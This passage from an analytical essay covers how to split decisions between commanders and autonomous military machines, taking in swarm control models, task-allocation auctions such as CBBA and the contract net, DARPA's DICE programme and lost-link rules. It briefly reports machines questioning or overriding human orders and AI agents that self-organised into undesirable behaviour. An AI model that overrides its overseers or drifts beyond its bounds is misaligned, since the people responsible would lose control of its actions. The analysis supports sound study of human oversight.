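Alberts, who had chaired SAS-085, and Kathy Conley presented the theory to a Pentagon advisory panel on autonomy in April 2015. They argued that autonomy is an approach to C2. They defined automation as delegating selected decision rights to agents that work within specified rules, and autonomy as delegating decision rights within the commander's intent. Their definition of autonomy covers humans, robots and software agents.

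A commander can then ask the same three questions about a robot as about a ship's captain: what may it decide, whom may it deal with, and what information does it get? The definition also sets a high standard for autonomy. An aircraft that turns back when its fuel reaches a stored reserve is only automated, however cleverly it calculates the reserve. To be autonomous in this sense, it would have to use the purpose of the search when choosing what to do. The orchestrator in the earlier example didn't do this, because it only stored the purpose as a line of text.

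The definition concerns permission, whereas engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean a machine's capacity to act without further input. An aircraft may be able to track a boat across the boundary without being permitted to. More dangerously, a commander may permit a machine to do something it can't do competently.

Alberts and Conley presented a simulation of how staff prepare files on potential targets. In the original process, each file went by e-mail to a fixed person, and the boards that approved targets met on a timetable. The redesigned process put files in a shared folder, gave work to whoever had capacity, and let staff approve priority targets as soon as the files were ready. Preparation took less time on average, and the workload evened out. This supports changing decision rights and information flow together, but the simulated workers were people in offices, not autonomous machines.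 On one slide, Alberts and Conley ask whether traditional or agile C2 is more appropriate for autonomous forces, and they answer only in general terms that it depends on the mission and circumstances.

### Moving command to wherever there is understanding

In *Power to the Edge…Sometimes*, Joel Brown (2005), a captain at the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, works through five rules for where to place command, each meant to repair the last. The first, centralising command, wastes what people at the edge know. The second, decentralising it, assumes that all the important information is at the edge, when some of it always comes from elsewhere. The third, which Brown takes from the military writer Robert Leonhard, gives the decision to whoever has the more accurate and timely information.

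Brown argues against Leonhard that information isn't understanding. His example is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex. Nearly everybody who looks at a chick sees the same bird, but only a few specialists can tell male from female, and they can't explain how. So under the fourth rule, command follows understanding. Brown also cites Richard Chilcoat's point that a shared network weakens the case for the edge. If a lieutenant and a general look at the same screen, the lieutenant's position on the battlefield gives him no special knowledge of what the screen shows.

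The fifth rule, which is Brown's own, also takes motive into account. Two commanders may both understand a campaign perfectly and still fight over fuel, as Patton and Montgomery did in France in 1944. Each wanted to continue his own advance, and neither had much reason to give way. Brown concludes that command should go to whoever both understands the situation and is committed to the best result for the whole force, even if their own part of it does worse. When resources are short, this will often mean a central commander.

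Machines change both halves of this rule. An aircraft will give up its fuel or its target if programmed to. But engineers can accidentally make each aircraft put its own results ahead of the group's, as Patton did. If they score each aircraft on the number of boats it identifies, every aircraft will head for the busy fishing grounds and none will search the empty water where a minelayer might choose to work. Designers can fix this by scoring the group as a whole. Understanding the situation is the harder half, because an aircraft's radar gives it information that the ship lacks, yet the officer may be the only one who knows what an empty deck means.

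Brown admits that nobody has a clear way to tell who understands a situation best at a given moment. His rule also treats understanding as something a person either has or lacks, but the choice is usually between someone who understands better and someone who can act sooner.

### Delay against accuracy

A simple model with invented numbers shows this trade-off. An aircraft detects something that requires a decision. Headquarters makes the right decision 95% of the time but takes 90 seconds, including message travel time. The aircraft's software is right 70% of the time and takes 5 seconds. A decision helps only if the situation is still the same when it arrives.

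Suppose the chance that the situation is unchanged after *t* seconds is exp(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time before it changes. Headquarters succeeds with probability 0.95 × exp(−90/*T*), and the aircraft with probability 0.70 × exp(−5/*T*). The aircraft does better when exp(85/*T*) is greater than 0.95/0.70, so when *T* is below 85/ln(0.95/0.70), or about 278 seconds.

| Average time before the situation changes | Headquarters right and in time | Aircraft right and in time |
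|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 21% | 64% |
| 278 seconds | 69% | 69% |
| 20 minutes | 88% | 70% |

The crossover point is very sensitive to its inputs. If better software made the aircraft right 85% of the time, it would do better than headquarters whenever *T* was below about 764 seconds, or nearly 13 minutes. If headquarters cut its delay to 30 seconds instead, the aircraft would do better only when *T* was below about 82 seconds. Investing in better aircraft software therefore strengthens the case for letting the aircraft decide, while investing in faster staff work weakens it.

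The most serious omission is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 point if it arrives in time and nothing if it arrives late, while a wrong decision loses *L* points whenever it arrives. With *T* at one minute, the aircraft does three times as well as headquarters in the table, but it also makes six times as many wrong decisions, so headquarters scores higher once *L* exceeds about 1.7. Taking an unnecessary photograph would lose far fewer points than that. Following a boat into another country's waters could lose far more, in which case the officer should accept that most of her orders will come too late. Alberts and Hayes made a similar exception for crises.

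The model also treats each decision in isolation. If all six aircraft request a decision at once and headquarters spends the full 90 seconds on each in turn, the last one waits nine minutes. Even with *T* at 20 minutes, that aircraft would have done better to decide for itself. But if the aircraft decide separately, each may make a choice that is right on its own but useless in combination with the others.

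Other assumptions are even less realistic. One is that the delay is fixed and the link always works, though enemies jam links. Another is that nobody can predict a change, though an experienced officer often can. A third is that the aircraft can't do something harmless and reversible while it waits for an answer, such as keeping its camera on the boat. The 70% is also an average. The software might be right 99% of the time about whether to climb over a rain cloud and 30% of the time about whether a fisherman is acting strangely. A commander who knew this would let the software decide when to climb but would judge the fisherman's behavior personally.

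### Scharre's four swarm models

A group of machines offers more options for where to make decisions than a single aircraft and its headquarters, because the machines can also make decisions among themselves. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four options, from the most to the least centralised.

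| Model | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Machines report to one planner, which tasks each of them | Quickly finds a good plan for the whole group | Needs high bandwidth; a detailed plan may not survive a sudden change |
| Hierarchical | "Squad" controllers direct small groups and answer to controllers above them | Puts some decisions closer to events | Still has to send a lot of data up and down |
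| Consensus | Machines exchange messages and settle matters by vote or auction | Works with low bandwidth | May need several rounds to reach a good answer |
| Emergent | Each machine reacts to its neighbours or to changes in its surroundings | Can work without any messages for an enemy to jam | People can't easily predict what the group will do |

The centralised version is hardly a swarm in the strict sense, because the machines coordinate more with the planner than with each other. The emergent version borrows from animal behaviour. Birds in a flock watch their neighbours, and termites build in response to what other termites have already built, which biologists call stigmergy.

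Scharre says decentralised swarms react quickly but may take longer to find the best solution. A single machine that needs no permission can dodge a missile at once, but the group may need many small adjustments before its members are sensibly spread out. A planner that can see all of them could spread them out in one step. A force that mainly needs quick reactions will therefore want a different command-and-control model from one that mainly needs an efficient search.

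Scharre's example of human decentralisation is the airborne landing in Normandy on D-Day, when paratroopers came down scattered across the countryside. This wrecked the Allied plan, but the Germans found it almost impossible to fight small groups that kept appearing around and behind them. The paratroopers could improvise because each knew roughly what the invasion was for. Machines that follow simple rules would be equally scattered but much less able to improvise, so his first criterion for choosing a model is how intelligent each machine is relative to the difficulty of its task.

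His other criteria are how much people know beforehand, how much the environment or mission may change, how fast the machines must react, how closely they must cooperate, how good their communications are, and how bad a poor solution or a failure would be. He would let a swarm change models during a mission. For example, it could use a central planner while it has bandwidth and decide locally when it doesn't. This is C2 agility applied to machines, and software can probably change its procedures faster than a headquarters can. The swarm's supervisors still have to know which model is running, or they may wait for requests that the machines have stopped sending.

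One operation can also use different control models at different levels. Scharre describes software for strategy games in which some agents controlled squads, others moved several squads, and others decided when to attack. In a real force, machines might avoid collisions by reacting to each other while a central program assigned their search areas and a person set the goals.

### Ubiquitous command and control

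In *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare* (2005), Dale Lambert and Jason Scholz of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation propose giving every platform a command and control capability, including frigates, fighters, uncrewed vehicles and missiles. They call this ubiquitous command and control.

One of Lambert and Scholz's arguments for spreading command and control across platforms is that it is more likely to survive attack. Headquarters are obvious targets for precise weapons. A spare headquarters gives a force one more chance, but if every platform can take over some of the work, command and control gets gradually worse as the enemy destroys platforms instead of ending with one hit. Software makes this practical, because copying a program to a thousand vehicles is much easier than training a thousand staffs. Lambert and Scholz want the copies to be similar but not identical,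 so that the machines can reach different conclusions and one of them may be right when the rest are wrong. Easy copying works against this, since it is easiest to put the same program, with the same faults, on every vehicle.

Their second argument is that when a superior in a hierarchy breaks a mission into tasks and gives one to each subordinate, the tasks still affect each other. With *M* tasks there are 2 to the power *M* possible groupings, most of which the superior ignores to keep the plan manageable. The six strips of the sea search have 64 groupings, 57 of which contain at least two strips. Not all of these matter much, because strips at opposite ends of the area hardly affect each other. But the officer's plan ignores the possibility that a boat may leave one strip just before an aircraft searches it and enter the next just afterwards.

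Lambert and Scholz suggest replacing mission command with "mission agreement", in which any person or machine may request or supply information and issue or accept tasks. Intent can start at the edge and spread inwards if enough others support it. A decision-maker that receives conflicting requests does what is best for the whole system, even if this goes against military rank. Authority comes from contract-like agreements between the parties and depends on competence. In *Ubiquitous command and control*, Scholz and Lambert (2007) later set out the framework as eight principles for societies of human and machine decision-makers.

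One proposed model for order without a headquarters is eBay, where buyers and sellers make their own deals and ratings steer customers away from cheats. But eBay is safe enough to use because a buyer who receives a broken lamp can often get his money back, and his complaint helps the seller's later customers. A platoon that accepts help from an unreliable drone may not survive to report it. Ratings could work for frequent, low-stakes tasks such as relaying messages or taking pictures, so those are reasonable places to begin.

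Lambert and Scholz also want machines to be able to override people in some cases. In their example, a missile sent to destroy a railway bridge detects a passenger train on it and waits until the train has passed. They think a machine that detects a breach of the rules of engagement should at least question the order, and a person's decision to overrule it would be recorded. This is one of their more persuasive ideas, because letting a machine refuse an attack is much safer than letting it begin one. Refusal still carries a risk, since a missile that mistakes a troop train for a passenger train lets the troops across. The train example is an illustration without test results, and Lambert and Scholz would settle the balance between human and machine decisions by experiment.

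### Uncrewed combat aircraft: cockpit or command centre

The U.S. Air Force faces a narrower version of the problem with its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. In 2024 it planned a force of more than 1,000. *Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares having a pilot flying nearby direct them with having a command centre on the ground do it. A pilot can respond faster to a surprise ("tactical responsiveness"), while a command centre sees the whole campaign and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most ("operational effectiveness").

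CSIS compares the two in three fictional air campaigns against an equally capable enemy, and its answer changes with the mission.

| Mission | What it involves | Who should direct the uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive counterair | Attacking enemy aircraft and air defences | The pilot |
| Defensive counterair | Protecting an area from aircraft and missiles | A command centre or radar aircraft |
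| Interdiction | Striking supplies and routes behind the front | A command centre |
| Strike coordination and reconnaissance | Hunting for mobile targets in a set area | The pilot |
| Close air support | Striking enemies near friendly troops | A controller with the troops |

In one example, two F-35 fighters fly with four uncrewed aircraft each and meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The leader orders the uncrewed aircraft to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back and regroup. In another, ships and ground launchers fire cruise missiles at a distant target, and a command centre sends uncrewed aircraft to escort the missiles. No pilot is in a good position to arrange the escort. In close air support, the edge may be the controller on the ground rather than the nearest aircraft, because the controller can see where the friendly troops are and the pilot may not.

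These judgments are sensible, but CSIS based them on hypothetical campaigns, and it calls for war games, simulations and exercises to test them. A pilot in a dogfight may be only two miles from an uncrewed aircraft but too busy to direct it. CSIS expects pilots to choose from preplanned missions, which the aircraft would then carry out with some initiative. The uncrewed aircraft would therefore make many of the fastest decisions itself, whoever was nominally directing it.

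The missions can also conflict. In a CSIS scenario, F-35s are sweeping for enemy fighters when the command centre learns of a threat to a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre diverts the F-35s' uncrewed aircraft to help, leaving the pilots at greater risk. That may be right for the campaign, but the pilots planned their attack around those aircraft. If both the pilot and the command centre have authority to direct a machine, somebody has to decide in advance whose order takes priority and how much warning the one overruled gets.

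### Dividing the decisions in the sea search

The same considerations can help divide the decisions in the naval officer's search between the center and the edge. The allocation below is a judgment, and better software or a slower radio would change it.

| Decision | Time available | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision | Seconds | Two lost aircraft | Each aircraft |
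| Look more closely at a vessel | A minute or two | Some fuel and a short delay | Each aircraft |
| Cover a gap after an engine fault | Several minutes | Unsearched water | The orchestrator, unless the officer objects |
| Retrace the route of a boat with an empty deck | Perhaps an hour | Mines in the convoy's path, or aircraft sent away for nothing | The officer |
| Follow a boat across the boundary | Minutes | A diplomatic incident | The officer's superiors |

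The aircraft has to avoid collisions on its own because no person could answer in time, even though a mistake would be serious. The officer's superiors keep the decision about crossing the boundary, even though their answer may come after the boat has gone, because a wrong crossing would be worse than losing the boat. The officer can't delegate that decision to an aircraft because she hasn't been given the authority to make it herself.

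Each decision that stays with a person needs a default for the machine to follow until an answer arrives. At the boundary, the aircraft could turn for home, circle with its camera on the boat, or cross unless someone objects. If headquarters reserves the decision to cross but lets a programmer choose the default, it has given the programmer most of that decision, because the boat will often be gone before anyone replies.

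## How do machines divide work among themselves?

Task allocation is the machine counterpart of a commander deciding which of three companies takes which of three objectives. A program takes a list of tasks, a list of machines and a score for each pairing, and looks for the assignment with the highest total score. The orchestrator on the naval officer's ship did this when it gave each aircraft a strip of sea. If jamming cuts the ship off, the aircraft have to allocate the tasks among themselves, as in Scharre's consensus model.

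Finding the best assignment is easy when each machine takes one task. Six aircraft can be assigned to six strips in 720 ways, and an ordinary computer finds the best one almost at once. The problem becomes much harder when each machine takes several tasks in a row, because how far it must travel to reach a target depends on where it was before. Four robots can divide ten targets among themselves in more than a billion ways, counting the order in which each robot visits its targets. Programs for large groups therefore usually look for a good assignment that can be found quickly, rather than the best one.

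### The contract net

One early method, described in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), copies the way a firm hires contractors. Smith developed it at a Canadian defence laboratory for networks of computers that had to share a job without a central controller. Any computer, or node, can be a manager, which assigns a task and monitors it, or a contractor, which carries it out. Many nodes are both at once, for different tasks.

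In the sea search, an aircraft with engine trouble could use the protocol to hand over the rest of its strip:

1. The aircraft announces the task. Its message describes the job briefly, states who may bid (aircraft with a working radar and an hour's fuel), lists what a bid must contain (position and fuel) and gives a deadline.
2. The other aircraft check whether they qualify and compare this task with any others on offer. Those that are free send a bid.
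3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. It needn't wait for the deadline if an early bid is good enough.
4. The winner searches the water and reports, either in stages or at the end. The manager can cancel the contract with a termination message.

A contractor may also split its task and subcontract the parts to others, forming a small chain of command that lasts only for that job. If the manager cancels the original contract, the subcontracts end too.

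Managers and bidders both have some choice over which machines they work with. In Smith's simulated example, a network of sensors and processors maps vehicle traffic. The processors act as managers and need sensors of different types spread over the whole area, while each sensor needs a nearby processor so that its messages get through. Each sensor therefore bids to the nearest manager, and each manager picks a well-spread set of sensors from the bids it receives.

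In Smith's scheme, a manager that receives no bids can ask every node to reply immediately with "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". It waits and tries again if all are busy, and may loosen the requirements if none is eligible. When a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again and award it to another node.

The protocol has no central node whose loss would stop all negotiation, but each contract still depends on its manager. If the aircraft with engine trouble crashes after awarding its strip, there is no manager to receive the winner's report or to reassign the strip if the winner also fails. Smith assumed that every node could reach every other through reliable links, and thought the method best suited to tasks that are fairly independent of each other.

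### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), an auction without a manager. Each vehicle keeps its own record of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it. The vehicles repeat three steps until their records agree.

1. **Bidding.** Each vehicle calculates how much every task would add to its score, given the tasks it already holds. It claims the most valuable one for which it can beat the highest known bid. It then recalculates and claims another, until it has a full "bundle" or can't win anything more.
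2. **Exchange of bids.** Each vehicle sends its record to those within radio range. Where two records disagree about a task, the higher bid normally wins, and time stamps help the vehicles to discard old news.
3. **Release of lost tasks.** A vehicle that another has outbid gives up the task, along with every task it added to its bundle afterwards. It then starts bidding again.

A vehicle has to release the later tasks because its bids for them relied on an assumption that is no longer true. An aircraft might bid high on strip 4 because it expects to be next door in strip 3. If a rival wins strip 3, the aircraft would have to fly much further to reach strip 4, so its old bid would be too high.

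Without a single manager to settle disputes, the vehicles have to pass news of each winning bid to one another. In the basic version, where all the vehicles exchange records in rounds, the number of rounds needed is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of radio hops between the two vehicles furthest apart. Six aircraft bidding for six strips would need at most six rounds if they could all hear each other. If they flew in a line and each could hear only its neighbours, they might need 30.

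Choi and colleagues also proved that the final assignment earns at least half the best possible score under three conditions. The vehicles must all be able to exchange messages, directly or through other vehicles. They must score the tasks from accurate information that doesn't change during the auction. The scores must also have diminishing returns, which means that holding one task never makes another more valuable.

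The figure of one half is easiest to explain when each vehicle takes one task. The auction then gives the same result as repeatedly awarding the highest remaining bid. Each award blocks at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same vehicle and one with the same task. Neither can be worth more than the award, or the auction would have chosen it first. The best assignment is therefore worth at most twice as much as the auction's.

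### Two aircraft and two areas

Aircraft A and B can each search one area. Area 1 is worth 10 points if A searches it and 9 if B does. Area 2 is worth 9 points if A searches it but only 1 if B does, perhaps because B would arrive with almost no fuel left. A second aircraft in the same area adds no points.

| How the aircraft choose | A searches | B searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link; each takes its own best area | Area 1 | Area 1 | 10 |
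| Highest bid first | Area 1 | Area 2 | 11 |
| Best assignment | Area 2 | Area 1 | 18 |

Under CBBA, both aircraft first claim area 1, with bids of 10 and 9. After they exchange records, B releases area 1 and bids 1 for area 2. No higher bid follows, so the auction ends with a total of 11, about 61% of the best possible score.

The auction goes wrong because each bid counts only what the aircraft would gain from an area and leaves out what it would lose by going to the other one. A would lose only 1 point by moving to area 2, while B would lose 8. If each aircraft bid the difference in points between the two areas, B would win area 1 and the total would be 18. That rule always works with two aircraft and two areas, but it can fail in larger groups.

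How much a swarm gains from radio contact depends mostly on whether the machine that loses an auction has something else useful to do. In this example, contact raises the total only from 10 to 11. If area 2 were worth 8 points to B, the same auction would produce 18, and contact would add 8 points.

### Bundles and tasks that affect each other

The condition about diminishing returns often fails in military work. Having one aircraft cover two strips in a single pass may be worth more than the sum of their separate scores, because a boat can slip between strips. The auction is then no longer guaranteed to reach at least half the best possible total score, and it may not settle on an assignment.

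In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended CBBA to tasks whose value depends on whether another task has been claimed or when it is performed. If a camera pass is useful only after a radar sweep, an optimistic bidder claims the camera pass on the assumption that another aircraft will claim the sweep, while a pessimistic bidder waits until one has. An optimistic aircraft can end up with a useless task, but if every aircraft is pessimistic, two tasks that depend on each other may never be claimed.

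Designers also have to decide how many tasks a machine may claim in advance. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets on a grid, using a version of CBBA that doesn't wait for fixed rounds. With perfect communications, raising the limit from one task to twelve cut the robots' combined travel by 19%, because each could plan an efficient route. But it also made the longest single route 46% longer, because a few robots did more of the work. The better limit therefore depends on whether an officer needs more to save fuel or to finish quickly.

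When the simulator dropped a quarter of the messages at random, combined travel was lowest with a limit of two tasks. A limit of twelve, which had been best on the perfect network, increased combined travel by 14% and the longest route by 30% compared with a limit of two. Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles leave more outdated claims for robots to resolve when messages are lost. Another algorithm in the study, in which each robot predicts a plan for the whole team, still did best with long bundles. The simulation had no obstacles or moving targets, and it dropped each message independently, whereas a jammer may block every message for minutes. Still, a team that tunes its software on a reliable network may choose a setting that works poorly when messages are lost.

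### Coordination by local rules

Machines can also divide work without making bids, by reacting only to their neighbours and surroundings, as in Scharre's emergent model. The six search aircraft could follow three rules: sweep back and forth, move away from any aircraft closer than ten kilometres, and turn towards any aircraft circling over a contact. If they see each other by camera, there are no messages to jam. If one crashes, its neighbours no longer move away from it, so they may drift into the water it was searching without any record of the loss.

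The same rules could also ruin the search, even though none of them requires the aircraft to abandon it. If one aircraft circles over a fishing boat, a neighbour may turn towards it and start circling too. Aircraft further away may then follow the neighbour, until all six are near the same boat. Or the spacing rule may push some of them out again, so that they fly in and out for an hour. The result depends on how strongly the aircraft follow each rule, how far apart they start and how quickly they react.

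John Conway's Game of Life is a well-known mathematical example. Each square on a grid is live or dead, and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead one becomes live if exactly three are. The results would be very hard to guess from this rule. A row of three live squares flips between horizontal and vertical forever. A row of four turns into a ring that never changes. A row of five breaks up into four flipping rows of three, and a row of six disappears after twelve steps.

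Feedback makes a swarm's behaviour hard to predict from its rules. In Conway's Game of Life, each square affects its neighbours, which then affect that square. Adding one live square can therefore change the whole outcome, and usually the only way to find out is to run the game. Designers of swarms have the same problem, and they also have to deal with wind and faulty sensors. They can run thousands of simulations, but a rule that works for six aircraft may still fail for sixty.

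### From the Navy's 2008 proposal to DARPA's DICE

*Concepts for Autonomous Command and Control*, a 2008 paper by Escobar and McDonnell from a U.S. Navy research centre in San Diego, described how a group of uncrewed vehicles might command and control itself. Software would translate the commander's intent into elementary actions, schedule them and assign each to a suitable vehicle. The group would also switch between centralised, localised and distributed structures, perhaps according to the number of vehicles in the area.

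Escobar and McDonnell noticed that a program that searches for the best assignment every few seconds may keep giving vehicles completely different jobs, so that the vehicles spend their time travelling between jobs. They proposed rewarding "persistence", meaning plans that resemble the last one. They also insisted that any self-organising structure "yield deterministic behavior(s)", so that the same conditions would always lead to the same result. Their paper presented concepts and did not report a trial, and they admitted that nobody yet knew which features of a situation should trigger a change of structure.

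When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, took up the problem in 2026, it did not require strict determinism. *DICE*, the web page for its programme on decentralised AI, describes the aim as teams of AI agents that organise themselves through direct contact with each other while staying under human control. The agents may differ in design, and many will use large language models. DARPA compares this with the internet, where simple local rules produce reliable behaviour across the whole network. But *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) tells applicants that the agency expects "statistical guarantees, not strict determinism". "Controlled" in the programme's name means that the agents stay within certain bounds and keep to their mission and roles.

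A statistical guarantee might be that the aircraft will cover the whole area in 95 searches out of 100. An officer could accept that rate for coverage but not for staying outside another country's boundary. Designers can build the boundary rule into every aircraft, so that it applies whatever the group does. Rules for individual aircraft don't prevent harm that only the group can cause. For example, six aircraft could each make a permitted pass over the same fishing boat and together convince the crew that their boat is under attack.

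DARPA's call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), includes an auction as one possible method. A person gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach. An agent with nothing to contribute passes the mission on. Another may bid for the part it can do and broadcast the rest, and this continues until what is left is small enough for a single agent. If an agent fails, the others auction only its task. The agents create the list of tasks as they divide the mission, whereas CBBA starts with an existing list.

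A DARPA programme aims to go from 500 agents exchanging 5,000 messages in its first phase to 100,000 agents exchanging a million in its third, which is ten messages per agent in both phases. If each of 100,000 agents sent one message to every other, the total would be about ten billion. The programme therefore allows the number of planning messages to grow with the square of the number of agents at first, but ideally only in proportion to it by the end.

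In the call, DARPA cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to explain why it wants a control program attached to each agent. It says that agents left to organise themselves there became less coherent and behaved in undesirable ways, even without enemy interference. DICE will run entirely in simulation. Proposals were due on 25 August 2026 and the first phase lasts nine months, so that phase's full results can't arrive before late May 2027.

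### Telling a swarm from a formation

In many impressive displays, the machines do not divide the work themselves. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, reported finding no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. They did not count light shows, teams that follow a leader, or a hundred drones under one operator. They compared two imaginary forces of 500 drones, one in which the drones fly scripted formations and each attacks a nearby enemy, and another in which the drones agree on one target each. In the scripted force, several drones may attack one target and leave another alone, which is the same mistake the two aircraft made when both searched area 1.

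Bates and Quick want the Pentagon to buy software for distributed systems, which Bates's company licenses. They say drones can't swarm without continuously agreeing on a shared picture of the world, yet they offer ants and bees as models, and no ant has a picture of the whole colony. DARPA assumes that its agents will have no synchronised shared picture. The claim that nobody has achieved swarming therefore depends partly on a strict definition that excludes groups that coordinate by simpler means.

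In a trial, testers can tell these cases apart by removing a machine without warning and then cutting the link to the operator and any central computer.

| Kind of group | After a machine drops out | After the outside link fails as well |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted formation | Its place stays empty | The script continues |
| Leader and followers | The rest continue, unless it was the leader | The same |
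| Central planner | The planner reassigns its task | Nobody reassigns anything |
| Machines that allocate their own tasks | Another machine takes over its task | Another machine can still take over |

A video of drones flying together does not show how they divided the work. The published tests of bidding are more informative because the programs do settle the assignments among themselves, but Lott and Honary ran their tests on a simulated grid. In 2025, Guillet, Grand and Lesire also used simulated robots to test I-CBBA, a variant of CBBA. These studies are much stronger evidence for the logic of machine bidding than for its use over a real sea.

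### What allocation leaves to people

Somebody has to decide which tasks to auction. If nobody adds retracing the empty minelayer's route to the list, none of the six aircraft will bid for it, however well they divide the rest. DARPA's auction would let agents invent tasks as they split up a mission. That might solve this problem, but it would also give them the right to decide what the tasks are, which CBBA leaves with people.

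People also have to decide what each task is worth. If the officer learned that the boat was more likely to be in area 2 and doubled that area's value, A's bid there would rise to 18. A would then win area 2 and B would take area 1, so the officer would have redirected both aircraft without giving either an order. This would also be the best assignment under the new values.

I-CBBA, from Guillet and colleagues, allows more direct intervention because one participant can bid on behalf of another. Control can therefore range from fully decentralised to fully human. An officer who knows that B's camera is faulty could enter a low bid for B and leave the rest of the auction alone.

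Finally, people have to decide when a task is no longer worth doing. If the convoy takes another route, the search has lost its purpose, but the aircraft will keep dividing up the strips because the strips still have scores. A contract-net manager can send a termination message, but it won't reach an aircraft whose radio is jammed, so the order also needs an expiry time.

Re-announcing failed tasks is riskier still. If an aircraft disappears over strip 4, the others will auction the strip and send a replacement. That is sensible if the engine failed, but if a hidden missile launcher shot the aircraft down, the auction may send the rest over it one at a time. A human commander would probably stop after the second loss and ask why. The aircraft need a limit on how many times they can re-auction the same strip before they leave it and wait for the officer.

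## What happens when links fail or a machine sends false information?

An aircraft that waits for the officer's answer needs a working radio link. Distance and bad weather weaken links, and an enemy can jam them by drowning the signal in noise. Often neither end can tell whether the last message got through. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no exchange of messages can completely remove this doubt.

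### The two generals problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger who needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way. Jim Gray, an American computer scientist, gave this problem its usual form in 1978.

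The first general sends the message "attack at dawn". He won't attack unless he knows it arrived, so the second general sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. The second general doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that the first won't attack without it. The first general therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose that *k* messages aren't enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary and *k* would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Zero messages aren't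 enough, because the second general would never hear of the attack, so one isn't enough either, nor is any larger number. This is true even if every message happens to arrive.

The generals lack common knowledge, which would require each to know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level. *Common knowledge revisited* shows that any procedure that never lets one general attack alone guarantees that neither ever attacks.

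*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the problem assumes the generals have no initial plan. Armed forces usually have one. Halpern and Moses count information that designers put into every machine beforehand as common knowledge among the machines. If all six search aircraft take off with the rule "sweep until four o'clock, then land", and their clocks agree, they can stop together without exchanging messages. Coordination becomes difficult when somebody changes the plan in flight.

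### A changed order in the sea search

Suppose the officer wants aircraft 3 and 4 to swap strips because aircraft 4 has the better camera. If only one of them receives the order, both will search the same strip, perhaps at the same height, and leave the other strip unsearched.

She can make this unlikely by repeating the order. If the radio loses each message 20% of the time and she sends the order three times, an aircraft misses all three copies with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the six aircraft misses the order is 1 − 0.992⁶, or about 4.7%, so roughly one changed order in 21 would leave the group working to two different plans.

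Acknowledgements help, but silence is easy to misread. Suppose each aircraft acknowledges every copy of the order it receives, and the radio also loses 20% of the acknowledgements. The officer then hears nothing from a given aircraft about 4.7% of the time (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), but the aircraft has missed the order only 0.8% of the time. When she hears nothing, there is an 83% chance that the aircraft is carrying out the new order anyway.

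These figures assume that losses are independent, but losses from jamming are not. If each aircraft has a 5% chance of being somewhere no message can reach, the chance that at least one of the six misses the order rises to about 30% with three copies. Sending ten copies lowers it only to 26%.

Although the proof rules out certainty that both aircraft will act, the officer can still arrange the exchange so that a missing message does little harm. Aircraft 3 first leaves its strip and reports that it has gone. Aircraft 4 enters that strip only after hearing this, and aircraft 3 takes over the other strip only after aircraft 4 reports in turn. If any message goes missing, an aircraft waits and some water stays unsearched, but the two never share a strip.

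### What an aircraft should do without a link

Every uncrewed vehicle needs a rule for what to do when it stops hearing from its commander. A recall is the hardest test of such a rule. In this case, the officer orders all six aircraft home because her government has just promised to keep aircraft out of the area. Five turn back, but the sixth doesn't receive the order.

| Rule | Cost if the missed order was a recall | Cost if there was no new order |
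|---|---|---|
| Return home | None | The search loses an aircraft whenever the link drops |
| Hold (circle and wait) | The aircraft stays in the forbidden area, burning fuel | A delay, and a predictable target |
| Continue on the last intent | The aircraft keeps searching until its fuel runs low, perhaps for hours | None |
| Continue until authority expires | The aircraft keeps searching until the time limit | None in a short outage; the rest of the search in a long one |

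An enemy with a jammer can make aircraft leave the area if they are set to return home when they lose their link, although this option looks safest in the middle column. An aircraft that flies straight back may also show the enemy where the ship is. If the aircraft can't transmit what they find, their operators get the results only after the aircraft return.

*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines one remedy for that last problem, sending the surviving drones along the routes of those that never came back. Its simulations covered 10,000 missions for each setting, but assumed that preparing a drone again takes no time and that a route gets no more dangerous with repeated use. The main reasons for a commander to hesitate, both given in the paper, are that recharging and reprogramming may take too long and that an enemy may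 notice the pattern.

Under mission command, people who lose contact are expected to keep acting on their commander's last known intent. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, intent guides subordinates "in lieu of further mission orders". A ship's captain who has heard nothing for a day knows that his orders are a day old, and may guess from other signs that the situation has changed. An uncrewed aircraft, however, follows an old order as if it were current unless its designers make it do otherwise. If it carries a weapon, it may carry out an attack that its commander has cancelled.

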